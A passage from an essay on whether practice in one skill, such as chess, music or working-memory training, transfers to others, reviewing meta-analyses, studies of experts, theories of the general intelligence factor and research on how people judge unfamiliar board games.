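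In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak withheld the hint from some students. They asked 27 students to memorize three stories, including the one about the fortress, in what looked like a memory test, and then set them the tumour puzzle. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 (92 per cent) solved the puzzle, compared with 3 of the 15 (20 per cent) who were not told. Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one of those three had used the fortress story. The two groups remembered it equally well, but 12 of the 15 students without a hint said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories.

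These groups were small. A textbook chapter, *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, gives figures that also include the pair's 1983 experiments. About 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle unaided, 30 per cent after reading the story, and between 75 and 92 per cent when also given the hint. Most of the improvement came from the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people seldom use an analogy spontaneously when the two problems come from different fields and look different on the surface. Within a single field, such as statistics or computer programming, beginners often use one worked example as a guide to the next.

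People can apply an idea from warfare to medicine, whereas Deep Blue could not apply anything from chess to another field. But people rarely think of the idea without a hint. The transfer reading requires them to do so fairly often, since a person alone with a new problem gets no hint. But spending a few minutes with a story is very different from years of practice, and an idea someone has used many times may come to mind more easily. People also seldom face a new problem alone, and a teacher or colleague may supply the hint.

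### Choosing a comparison group

To find out whether longer practice builds a general ability, researchers give people weeks of lessons and test them on something else before and after. They need a comparison group, because children improve as they grow older and get used to the test. The easiest choice is a passive control group, which carries on as usual. But children who take chess lessons also get a new activity, an enthusiastic instructor, and teachers and classmates who expect an improvement. Any of these might raise a child's scores for a while.

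An active control group gets all of that without the chess, usually by learning something else. Gobet and Sala want the alternative to be mentally demanding and the participants to believe in it, but many trials don't meet this standard. A laboratory in Padua trained older adults' working memory in more than ten studies and nearly always found medium to large benefits, some of them on tests unlike the training. But its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives. When other researchers used the same memory training and gave the control group a demanding visual search task, they found a small improvement on similar memory tasks and no far transfer.

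Researchers disagree about whether the choice of control group matters. Au and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier studies and found no meaningful difference between active and passive groups. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues counted some trials more than once, left out everything after 2016, and mixed near transfer with far transfer. The last point is probably the most important, because Gobet and Sala also find little or no placebo effect in near transfer. They put the placebo effect at 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations at most for far transfer after working memory training, and find none in video-game training. An active control group therefore matters a good deal in some fields but hardly at all in others.

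### Twenty-two thousand people

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the larger ones. A second-order meta-analysis does the same with the results of meta-analyses. Gobet and Sala summarize one that covered 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The effect sizes below are for far transfer only. The first includes trials with either kind of control group, while the second includes only trials with active control groups and is corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes more readily than failures.

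| Training | Uncorrected effect (samples) | Corrected effect (samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 (25) | 0.01 (15) |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44) | 0.00 (27) |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 (32) | −0.01 (34) |
| Exercise video games, older adults | 0.15 (11) | −0.02 (8) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | −0.02 (17) |
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.01 (3) |
| Average across all the meta-analyses of far transfer | 0.12 | 0.00 |

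The uncorrected average effect of 0.12 is small, and no effect remains after the corrections. An effect of 0.12 would move a child from the middle of her class to about the 55th percentile, or add roughly two points to an IQ score.

In their earlier paper on chess, music and working memory, Sala and Gobet did find near transfer. Children who trained their working memory did 0.44 standard deviations better on other memory tasks than active control groups did, but the improvement didn't extend to reasoning or schoolwork.

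The corrected figure for chess rests on only three samples, so it is weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because it agrees with the other figures, which rest on much more evidence. None of the programmes taught drawing or any other visual art, so extending the result to art assumes that a drawing class works roughly as a music class does.

### Chess lessons in Italy and England

An earlier meta-analysis had made chess look more promising, with effects of 0.34 overall and 0.38 on mathematics, but hardly any of its studies used an active control group. Sala and Gobet therefore ran two experiments in Italian primary schools that compared chess with other board games (*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, 2017).

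The first involved 233 children with an average age of eight and a half. Three classes had 25 hours of chess lessons, four had 25 hours of checkers, and four had only their ordinary lessons. Professional instructors taught both games, mostly through problems such as finding the best move or working out who was ahead. Before and after the lessons, the children took a mathematics test of six questions from an international survey and filled in a questionnaire about how they monitored their own thinking. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess players averaged 1.64 out of 6, the checkers players 1.75 and the other children 1.83. These differences could easily have arisen by chance, as could those on the questionnaire.

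In the second experiment, which involved 52 children, one class learned chess, one learned Go and one kept its ordinary lessons. This time the games replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science, and one instructor taught both games. The chess class averaged 2.30 on the mathematics test, the Go class 1.63 and the ordinary class 2.60. Most of these differences could also be due to chance, but the order is consistent with mathematics lessons improving mathematics scores more than board games do.

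Neither experiment could have detected a small benefit. The first compared 53 chess players with 98 children in ordinary lessons, which gives a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation either way. Allowing for the fact that children in the same class share a teacher would widen it. Sala and Gobet assigned classes at random only in the second experiment, but with one class for each activity, the effect of the activity can't be separated from differences between the classes. The test also measures ability only roughly, since it has six questions and most children score about two.

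A trial in England by Jerrim and colleagues (2016), which Sala and Gobet summarize, had far more pupils. It randomly assigned classes of nine- and ten-year-olds, so that 1,965 pupils had 25 to 30 hours of chess lessons over a year and 1,900 had none. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups did equally well in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy. The control group was passive, so excitement and high expectations could have raised only the chess players' scores, which if anything should have favoured chess. The examinations may have been too easy to separate the best pupils. A short-lived benefit might also have faded before the examinations, but a benefit that disappears within a year would be little use for improving children's schoolwork.

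Chess and mathematics share some elements. The pieces have point values to add up, and the board is a grid. Sala and Gobet suggest that teachers could make such links explicit, for example by using the board to introduce graphs, or the king's moves to show that there is more than one way to measure distance. Pointing out the links is much like giving Gick and Holyoak's hint. It might well work, but students would then be learning the mathematics directly rather than transferring skills from chess.

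### Music lessons

Music has a much larger body of evidence. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) combined 54 studies of 6,984 children with no previous formal music training. The typical programme lasted about 30 hours, and the longest 507. The studies measured memory, reasoning, language, mental speed and schoolwork.

Overall, the children who learned music did 0.18 standard deviations better than those who didn't. The benefit was 0.23 in comparisons with passive control groups and 0.06 in comparisons with active ones. Random assignment made a similar difference. After Sala and Gobet excluded a few extreme results, the studies with passive control groups showed a benefit of 0.25 without random assignment and 0.06 with it. Most of the apparent effect of music lessons therefore seems to come from novelty and expectation, or from differences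 between the children who take lessons and those who don't.

Sala and Gobet conclude that the true effect is zero, but their case depends partly on which studies they include. With all the active-control studies included, the estimate of 0.06 is uncertain enough to fit either no benefit or a small one, and their statistical test slightly favours a benefit. They then removed three studies in which the groups had differed by about one standard deviation in IQ before the lessons began, along with a few other unusually influential results. The estimate fell to −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.11 to 0.07, and the test now favoured no effect by about 16 to 1. The removals seem reasonable, particularly those of the three studies with unequal groups. But a sceptical reader could accept that the effect is small without accepting that it is zero.

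A meta-analysis by Cooper (2019), which Sala and Gobet discuss, was more favourable. It found a benefit with an effect size of 0.28 across 21 studies, and 0.21 in studies with active control groups. It covered 1,767 children, about a quarter as many as Sala and Gobet's. The two largest randomized trials of music lessons, including one of Venezuela's El Sistema programme, found no effect on any cognitive or academic skill.

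If music exercised a general faculty, more lessons should also produce more improvement. Sala and Gobet found no sign of this, whether they measured training in hours, weeks or sessions. They also report a study of twins by Mosing and colleagues, in which the twin who had trained in music had no higher IQ than the one who hadn't. Twins share a home and many or all of their genes, so the comparison removes much of what usually distinguishes children who take up an instrument from those who don't. The study also covers music as people actually pursue it, outside a 30-hour school trial.

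### Training the general part directly

Some programmes train supposedly general abilities directly, rather than through chess or music. Companies sell them to athletes on the theory that a footballer who has to make split-second decisions will benefit from thinking faster. Fransen (2024), in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer of General Perceptual*, found that reviews of this work do not support that theory. In one study, nine footballers practised with a commercial attention trainer and were compared with seven active controls. Coaches thought that the trained players' passing had improved, but not their dribbling or shooting. This is very weak evidence, because all sixteen players came from one team and nothing prevented the researchers or players from knowing who had trained.

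Athletes have also trained in stroboscopic glasses, which block their vision intermittently. Fransen reports fairly good evidence that this improves performance on tests of vision and short-term memory, but the evidence that it helps in an actual sport is inconclusive or negative. His article is an opinion piece and relies partly on the second-order meta-analysis above, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. But it extends the pattern to physical skills, which the trials in schools hardly cover.

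Edwards, Chu and colleagues (September 2026), in *Evaluating the effects of inhibitory control training as a universal prevention strategy*, randomly assigned 123 Australian children aged eight to eleven to one of two computer games. One game trained self-restraint by requiring the children to respond to some signals and hold back on others. In the other, which served as an active control, they identified pictures. Both groups played for ten minutes a day over 15 school days. The researchers then tested the children's self-restraint on other tasks, their ability to switch between tasks and update their memory, their mathematics and their moods, and repeated the tests one and three months later. They found no improvement in self-restraint on the other tasks and little sign of benefits elsewhere. Some results slightly favoured the control group.

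This is only weak evidence against far transfer, because if two and a half hours of practice didn't improve self-restraint in general, there was nothing to carry over to mathematics. A larger trial by Ganesan and colleagues, which Edwards and colleagues describe, is more informative. In it, 235 children were asked to play a similar game for 15 minutes a day over eight weeks. Unlike an active control group, they got better at holding back, but their memory and ability to switch between tasks stayed the same.

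### Objections from researchers in the field

Green and colleagues (2019), a group of 48 cognitive training researchers, reject the kind of averaging that produces these results. According to Gobet and Sala, the researchers argue that each type of training differs from the others and should have its own pattern of effects, so a category such as "brain training" isn't useful. The researchers also argue that studies in the field use such different methods that comparing them is difficult or impossible. They want more funding for large, careful trials.

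This worry is sensible in principle, because if one programme in ten worked, an average over all ten would make it look as though none did. Gobet and Sala answer that results would then vary more than chance alone would explain. They cite a demonstration by the methodologists Schmidt and Hunter, who simulated 30 studies of about 40 people each. The true correlation was 0.33 in every study, but the observed correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. Someone who thought the studies were real could have invented reasons why the effect was strong in some organizations and absent in others.

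The same test applies to the training programmes. If they all had the same true effect, chance would produce a variance of about 0.0024 between their uncorrected averages, but the actual variance was only about 0.0013. Chance is therefore enough to explain the gap between music at 0.19 and action games at 0.08. Gobet and Sala also found very little variation beyond what chance would produce within the individual meta-analyses.

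They use a similar argument against the suggestion that training helps some people and not others. For the average effect to be exactly zero, training would have to harm some people as much as it helped others, and nobody has a good reason to think that chess lessons impair children's thinking.

Both replies are good, but they rule out large hidden effects better than small or rare ones. A programme that helped one child in twenty by half a standard deviation would raise the average by 0.025 standard deviations, which none of these meta-analyses could reliably distinguish from zero. When Gobet and Sala write that far-transfer effects "do not exist", they claim somewhat more than their figures support. A safer conclusion is that the average effect of the programmes people have tried is close to zero, and that nobody has found one that reliably does better. This still counts against the transfer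 reading, because transfer through a faculty that serves almost every field shouldn't depend on finding exactly the right programme.

### Schooling

School is the best candidate for training that does raise general abilities. In their paper on music, Sala and Gobet cite Ritchie and Tucker-Drob for one possible explanation, that better reading may help people acquire new skills and so perform better on IQ tests. School also lasts much longer than the trials. One could fairly object that 25 hours of training is too short, but children spend thousands of hours in class.

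Ritchie and Tucker-Drob hold that schooling raises scores on intelligence tests. Years of varied practice could have strengthened a general faculty, but Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected the gain without one. School teaches vocabulary and arithmetic, and gives children years of practice in following written instructions and working against the clock. Intelligence tests call for many of the same things. Support for a general faculty would have to come from improvement on tasks that have little in common with lessons or tests, for instance if an extra year of school made people learn to drive in fewer hours.

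### A capacity that practice leaves alone

The trials count against a faculty that grows stronger with practice in any one field, but not against one that practice leaves unchanged. Being tall, for example, helps in both basketball and volleyball, even though a trial of basketball lessons would find no effect on height. The single capacity of the common-learner reading might likewise stay much the same however people use it.

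Gobet and Sala argue that theories based on learning to learn predict far transfer, and that the absence of far transfer shows these theories to be wrong. This is evidence against the idea that training improves the capacity to learn, but not against the idea that people have such a capacity. Even the evidence against improvement needs some care, because most of the trials measured how well people did on a test after training rather than how quickly they could learn something new. Thorndike and Woodworth noted this gap in their own experiments, where practice in one skill might fail to improve another and still help people to improve at it faster.

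The English chess trial gives some evidence about whether chess makes pupils faster learners in other subjects. The pupils took their examinations a year after the chess lessons ended. If chess had made them faster learners, they would have had that year to pull ahead in mathematics and science, but they did not. A more direct test would be to measure how many hours knowing chess saves someone learning Go.

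The trials may have been too short to detect a faculty that practice builds slowly. A nine-year-old has been learning things all her life, and 25 hours of chess can add very little. The music studies don't support this possibility, since longer programmes did no better than short ones, but even 507 hours is a small part of a childhood. If the faculty needs many years of varied experience to grow, and a few hundred extra hours make no visible difference, a trial of ordinary length can't distinguish it from a fixed one.

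The many-tools view also fits the results, since on that view chess lessons would raise mathematics scores only if the test used the tools that the lessons had improved. Training trials don't provide evidence about how abilities vary from person to person, which is needed to choose between that view and a fixed learning capacity.

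## Comparisons of experts and the correlation between mental tests

Experts have practised for far longer than the children in any training trial. If years of practice in one field build a general ability, experts should also do better on tests outside that field. Researchers have also given many different tests to the same people to see how strongly the scores correlate. This evidence bears more directly on whether people have a single learning capacity or many separate tools.

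### Practice or selection

When chess players do better than non-players on a reasoning test, the cause may be practice, the selection of able people, or something that encouraged both chess and reasoning, such as parents who enjoy puzzles. Testing more people measures the difference more precisely but doesn't show which explanation is right. A comparison that finds no difference is more informative, because practice could then have had a large benefit only if the experts had started out behind by about the same amount.

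Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument*, combined seven studies of 485 people and found that chess players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than non-players on tests related to intelligence (plausible range 0.26 to 0.72). They were testing the psychologist Anders Ericsson's suggestion that experts in fields such as science may have high scores only because universities use similar tests to decide whom to train. Chess clubs don't require an entrance test, so such selection can't explain the players' advantage.

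But people still choose whether to play chess. In one of the seven studies, the players were children at two schools who had signed up for a chess course. Sala and colleagues accept that such comparisons can't establish what causes the difference. The average difference may also be too low, since most of the studies compared people with similar amounts of schooling, and one chose non-players who were as intelligent as the players.

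Chess players' advantage seems to be largest on tests that resemble chess. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 Argentine players, including seven grandmasters, with 25 psychology students. One test was the Tower of London, a puzzle that involves planning how to move balls between pegs to match a pattern. The players solved 98 per cent of the problems and the students 72 per cent. Another test had three questions with tempting wrong answers. For instance, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. The players got 69 per cent of these questions right and the students 25 per cent.

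These advantages, 1.23 and 1.54 standard deviations, are two of the three largest in the earlier meta-analysis, which had already used the same data. Campitelli and colleagues chose the tests because they, like chess, require people to look ahead and distrust their first idea. The results therefore fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements at least as well as they fit a general ability. But the researchers did not measure intelligence, and the players may have tried harder.

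In the first of two earlier studies by Unterrainer and colleagues, chess players spent much longer than non-players planning their moves in the Tower of London, and did 0.72 standard deviations better. In the second, the researchers limited the planning time, and the advantage fell to 0.25. Patience could explain much of the difference, but the second study, unlike the first, also matched the groups for intelligence, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the fall could be due to chance.

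### Intelligence among chess players

If a general ability helps people learn chess, stronger players should tend to have more of it. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 people. Chess skill correlated 0.24 with fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with mental speed, and 0.22 with vocabulary and general knowledge. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

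Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) later corrected an error in how they had handled studies with several tests. The average correlation between general ability and chess skill fell from 0.24 to 0.22, and the correlations for speed and knowledge were no longer statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that the other accounts for, so general ability accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in chess skill. The other 95 per cent comes from practice, more specific abilities, the age at which people start, and luck.

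The original analysis found a higher correlation with fluid reasoning among young players (0.32) than among adults (0.11), and among unranked players (0.32) than among ranked ones (0.14). Ericsson would explain this by saying that experts come to rely on what they have learned in their field, so general ability matters less and less. Burgoyne and colleagues, however, cite research in which intelligence predicted job performance equally well at all levels of experience. The chess figures also can't separate the effects of age and skill, because all the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not.

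Studying only successful players can also hide the benefit of intelligence. A player can reach an elite group through unusual intelligence or unusual amounts of practice, so its less intelligent members will probably have practised more. Within the group, intelligence and skill might then appear unrelated or even negatively correlated. In one elite group of young players, the correlation between IQ and chess skill was −0.51. Including that group reduced the average correlation for full IQ tests from 0.24 to 0.10.

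Chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal (0.19) or visuospatial ability (0.13). Among adults, the correlation with visuospatial ability was only 0.03. This makes it less likely that skill at reading a chessboard would help a strong player draw or park a car.

### What chess masters remember

William Chase and Herbert Simon reported the best-known experiment on chess skill in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did much better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but his advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

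A generally superior memory would have helped with both kinds of position. Chase and Simon proposed that players instead learn to recognize many "chunks", small groups of pieces that often occur together. A master can remember a few chunks where a beginner has to remember many separate pieces. Some chunks also bring to mind moves that are usually good in such positions. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* supports this account. Players with higher ratings tended to remember larger chunks from real games, but ratings did not significantly predict the average size of players' largest chunks from random positions.

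Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts in several fields keep some advantage even on random material. They point out that random material still contains a few familiar groups by chance, so theories based on small chunks predict a small advantage. The advantage is therefore weak evidence for a better general memory.

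This knowledge can be narrow even within chess. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialize in particular openings, the first moves of a game. The players were about one standard deviation better at remembering positions and solving problems from their own openings than from openings they didn't play. A grandmaster outside her speciality would play only like a master, the rank below. She would still be far better than a beginner, so much of her skill carries over, but both kinds of position share the same board, pieces and rules. Sala and Gobet report similarly partial transfer between cardiology and neurology.

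### Go experts and changes of game

Go, which Koreans call Baduk, provides another test of whether long practice improves memory in general. *Beyond Domain-Specific Expertise* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared 15 Baduk experts with 15 novices. The experts were about 17 years old and had trained for more than 12 years on average. Everyone watched a series of faces appear in different places on a screen. In some rounds they pressed a button when the face matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier, and in other rounds they did so when its position matched.

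The experts were right 77 per cent of the time for faces and the novices 78 per cent. For positions, the experts scored 93 per cent and the novices 90 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is striking after 12 years of a game that requires players to remember positions and imagine future ones. But with 15 people in each group, the margin of error is about three quarters of a standard deviation either way, so the study could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one in the chess meta-analysis.

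The researchers also scanned the participants' brains. When participants went from an easy control task to the memory task with faces, activity in part of the left parietal cortex increased more in the experts than in the novices. This was because the experts' activity was lower during the control task. During the memory task, it was about the same as the novices'. The experts also had stronger connections between frontal and parietal regions. These differences might reflect years of playing Baduk, but they don't show that the experts had better memories.

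*Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of apparently the same people, compared 17 experts with 16 novices. The experts had more grey matter in the nucleus accumbens and less in the right amygdala, two regions involved in emotion. The experts' average IQ was 93 and the novices' was 101, so people can become very good at Go without a high IQ. In the chess studies that gave full IQ tests, the average was about 120. The Go comparison can't show how playing affects IQ, because the later paper describes the novices as matched to the experts in IQ.

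The best-known cases of players moving between chess and Go or shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, are anecdotes. Larry Kaufman, an American chess grandmaster, became one of the strongest Western shogi players, and the Japanese shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu became one of his country's strongest chess players. Both men may have had a talent for such games before learning either, and nobody knows how long they would have taken to learn the second game without the first.

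Chase and Simon's theory suggests that a chess player who takes up Go should have a fairly small head start. She knows how to look ahead and how to study, but her chess chunks are useless in Go, which has no kings or pawns. Starting age also complicates the comparison. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which 24 per cent of players who started chess by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with 2 per cent of those who started later. A chess master who takes up Go at 30 might therefore fall short of Go masters because she started late, even if chess helped her.

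### Trained eyes

Drawing a scene accurately requires close attention to sizes, angles and shades, which seems like a skill that would be useful outside art. But an artist may draw accurately either because she sees more accurately than other people or because she is better at checking her sketch, for instance by holding up a pencil to compare lengths. Only seeing more accurately would help her judge whether a car will fit into a gap. A fair test would ask artists and other people to judge sizes or angles without drawing.

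A study of factory inspectors tested visual training in a similar way. In *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, MacPherson, Gillebert and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment by Visalli and Vallesi in which 24 fruit quality inspectors and 23 other people searched pictures on a screen for oranges or for a Smurfette doll. The inspectors were faster at finding the doll and at deciding that either object was absent. Surprisingly, they had no clear advantage at finding an orange when one was there.

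This suggests that visual practice can carry over to unfamiliar objects. But searching for a doll is much like searching for a bad orange, so it would count as near transfer. Quick and careful people may also be more likely to become inspectors. The result gives some reason to expect that an artist's practice would help her judge shapes she has never drawn, but much less reason to expect that it would help her learn chess.

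### The general factor

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The table gives an invented example of correlations between four tests.

| | Puzzles | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
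| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, and each is the product of two values, one for each test. The values are 0.8 for puzzles, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for vocabulary and 0.5 for digit memory. The correlation between puzzles and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the correlation between vocabulary and digit memory is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

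These values are called loadings, and they measure how closely each test is related to a single underlying quantity, the general factor. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores on that test that the factor accounts for. This share is 64 per cent for puzzles and 25 per cent for digit memory, and it averages about 44 per cent over the four tests. Real tests fit the pattern less neatly, and researchers usually need further factors for groups of similar tests.

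The general factor may measure a real capacity that helps with every test. This would fit the common-learner reading, since someone with a better learning capacity would have learned more words, more arithmetic and more ways of solving puzzles. But the table only summarizes how scores vary together, and the same numbers can arise without any such capacity.

### Overlapping processes

Suppose the mind has 100 separate processes, and how good a person is at one says nothing about how good she is at any other. Puzzles use 64 of them, arithmetic 49, vocabulary 36 and digit memory 25. A person's score on a test is the sum of her abilities in the processes it uses. If each test draws on a random selection, puzzles and arithmetic will have about 31 processes in common, which is 64 per cent of 49. The correlation between two such tests is the number of shared processes divided by the square root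 of the product of the two totals:

correlation = 31.36 / √(64 × 49) = 31.36 / 56 = 0.56

This matches the figure in the table, and the other five figures can be calculated the same way. Yet only about three of the hundred processes would be used in all four tests. A statistician who saw only the scores would find a perfect general factor, even though the people tested had no general ability.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this kind against Spearman. Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway developed much later, is a more realistic version. It holds that the processes shared by many different tests are mostly executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, while others, such as those for handling words or shapes, are more specialized. It also holds that strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in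 another. Someone who keeps losing track of the question will do badly on both a vocabulary test and a puzzle, however many words she knows. This is close to the many-tools view, with some tools much more widely useful than others.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a theory called mutualism, in which the correlations arise because abilities improve each other as a child develops. Better reading gives the child more to reason about, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. Abilities that were unrelated at first therefore become correlated.

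A simplified version with two abilities shows how this works. Let *a* and *b* be a child's separate potentials for puzzles and arithmetic, which are unrelated and vary equally from child to child. Each ability ends up equal to its own potential plus a fraction *c* of the other ability:

puzzles = *a* + *c* × arithmetic

arithmetic = *b* + *c* × puzzles

The correlation between the two abilities is then 2*c* / (1 + *c*²). If *c* is 0.3, the correlation is 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55, almost the same as in the table. A child whose potential is ten points above average for puzzles and average for arithmetic will end up 11 points above average in puzzles and 3.3 points above in arithmetic. With four abilities and suitable fractions, the model can reproduce the whole table, again without a general capacity.

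Mutualism depends on abilities benefiting one another, however, and the training trials found little sign of that. If *c* were 0.3, the 0.44 standard deviations that children gained on other memory tasks should have raised their reasoning by about 0.13, but the corrected average for far transfer was 0.01. A supporter could reply that the children got better at memory tasks without gaining much underlying ability, or that the benefits take years to appear. Both are possible, but the second would make the theory much harder to test.

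In the simplest form of mutualism, correlations between tests should grow during childhood. But MacPherson and colleagues report that researchers find a single factor in preschool children's executive abilities, two at primary school and three in adolescence. That looks more like one ability dividing into several than several joining together. The pattern may partly reflect the tests, though, since very young children can fail almost any task by not understanding the instructions.

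Executive abilities become more closely correlated again late in life. MacPherson and colleagues also describe a study of 444 people aged 18 to 99, in which the correlations between tasks such as planning and finding words increased with age. A decline that affects much of the brain would produce this, because people whose brains had aged more would do worse on every task. Older people haven't acquired a new faculty, so the strength of a general factor is a poor guide to whether a general faculty exists.

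### The multiple-demand network

A general ability might also have a location in the brain. Scans show that a set of regions, which neuroscientists call the multiple-demand network, becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The network includes parts of the frontal lobes, the anterior insula and a groove in the parietal lobe. According to MacPherson and colleagues, the same regions are active during tests of fluid intelligence, and damage to the frontal lobes lowers scores on these tests, particularly when the damage includes parts of the network.

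The effects of damage are more convincing than the scans, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Together, the two kinds of evidence count strongly against the extreme modular view. If chess, driving and drawing all depend on this network when they are difficult, the network meets part of the requirement for a single faculty.

But the network covers several regions, which may do different jobs. One might keep the goal in mind while another directs attention, as process overlap theory would predict. In a study of 251 adults in their twenties, performance on six executive tasks showed a common factor and separate factors for updating memory and switching between tasks. This result fits a partly shared system better than a single capacity or a set of unrelated abilities.

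The network also seems to be better evidence about how people solve hard problems than about how they learn. A person with damage to it might struggle with a new puzzle but still slowly become good at drawing. To show that the network is a shared system for learning, researchers would need to find that damage to it slows the learning of many skills, including physical ones, by similar amounts.

### From test scores to learning speed

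Most mental tests measure how well people perform at the time of testing, while the common-learner reading concerns how quickly they improve. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* describes one of the more relevant studies, in which people with little or no musical experience took mental ability tests and then learned a simple piano piece. A general intelligence factor accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences in how fast they learned, compared with the 5 per cent for chess skill. The figure may be higher because the pianists were all beginners and had the same lessons.

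If the factor explained 30 per cent of the differences in learning speed for every skill, and nothing else linked the skills, learning speeds for any two skills would correlate at 0.30. How fast people learned the piano would then account for only 9 per cent of the differences in how fast they learned to draw. Learning speed is hard to measure accurately, so the true relationship could be stronger. But a common learner that explained most of the differences between people should produce correlations well above 0.30. Testing that would require the same people to learn several unrelated skills from the beginning.

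Low correlations wouldn't rule out a common learner either. Correlations only describe how people differ, so a capacity that everyone had equally would not affect them. If every car in a race had the same engine, differences in their times would come from the tyres and the drivers, although no car could move without an engine. The hypothesis is mainly about what people have and Deep Blue lacked, and people could share a single learning capacity of that kind even if the general factor came entirely from overlapping processes. The positive correlations make a common learner somewhat more plausible than it would be if abilities were unrelated, but they fit a set of widely shared tools about equally well.

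## How people approach games they have never played

A capacity for transferring skills should affect how people handle an unfamiliar task, even if everyone has it equally. Games are convenient for studying this because a researcher can invent a new one and record every move. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Nature, July 2026), Collins, Zhang and colleagues tested more than 1,000 people on 121 two-player board games, almost all of them new to the participants.

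The games are variants of tic-tac-toe in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid, and usually the first to get a certain number in a row wins. The games differ in the size of the board, the length of the line and whether diagonals count. In some, one player gets an extra piece on the first turn, and in others the first player to complete a line loses.

In one experiment, 238 people judged games they had not played. They read the rules, could try out moves on an empty board, and had to think for at least a minute. They then estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw. The researchers used these answers to calculate the first player's expected payoff, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For instance, if someone expects the first player to win half the time, lose a quarter of the time and draw the rest, the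 payoff is 0.25.

These judgements were fairly good. The researchers could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, and those estimates explained 62 per cent of the variance in people's average judgements.

### A short-sighted player

Collins and colleagues explain the judgements with a computer model they call the Intuitive Gamer. It takes each player's goal from the rules, such as four in a row without diagonals. On each turn it scores every legal move, looking no further ahead than that move. The score depends on how far the move extends the player's own line and how much it blocks the opponent's, with a little added for squares near the centre. The model then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge a whole game, it plays about six simulated games against itself and counts the results.

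Suppose the board is a single row of five squares and three in a row wins. Black has a piece on square 2, White has one on square 5, and it is Black's turn. The score of a move is

score = 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ + 2ᶜ

Here *a* is the length of the black line that the move would create, if that line could still grow to three. It is 0 if the new piece touches no other black piece. *b* is the length of the line White would get by moving to the same square, minus 0.5 because people tend to care more about attack than defence. *c* falls from 1 at the centre of the board to 0 at the squares farthest away. Moves that win at once, or prevent an immediate loss, get extra weight, but no such move is possible here.

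| Black moves to | Own line | Blocking | Centre | Score | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 4.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 5.71 | 23% |
| Square 3 | 4.00 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 6.71 | 63% |
| Square 4 | 1.00 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 5.24 | 14% |

Each extra point makes a move about 2.7 times as likely, so the model chooses square 3 much more often than square 1.

Square 3 is a winning move, because Black would then threaten to complete a line at both square 1 and square 4, and White could block only one. But the model doesn't search far enough ahead to find this win, and rates square 3 above square 1 only because square 3 is nearer the centre. A player who looked two moves further ahead would always choose square 3.

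People's judgements look like those of the short-sighted player. The Intuitive Gamer's payoffs matched people's average judgements with an R² of 0.81. One half of the participants matched the other half at only 0.82, so no model could have done much better. A model that looked about five moves ahead reached 0.65, although it examined roughly 500 times as many positions as the Intuitive Gamer. Random play reached 0.47, probably because some rules favour one player or produce draws however people play. The figure of six imaginary games comes from how much people disagreed, since with many more games the model's simulated players would have agreed with each other more than people did.

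Imagining how a game would play out also seems to help people decide whether it is worth playing. Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. Three features of the model's imagined games (how balanced they were, how much they rewarded thought and how long they lasted) predicted these ratings almost as well as possible, given the noise in the ratings.

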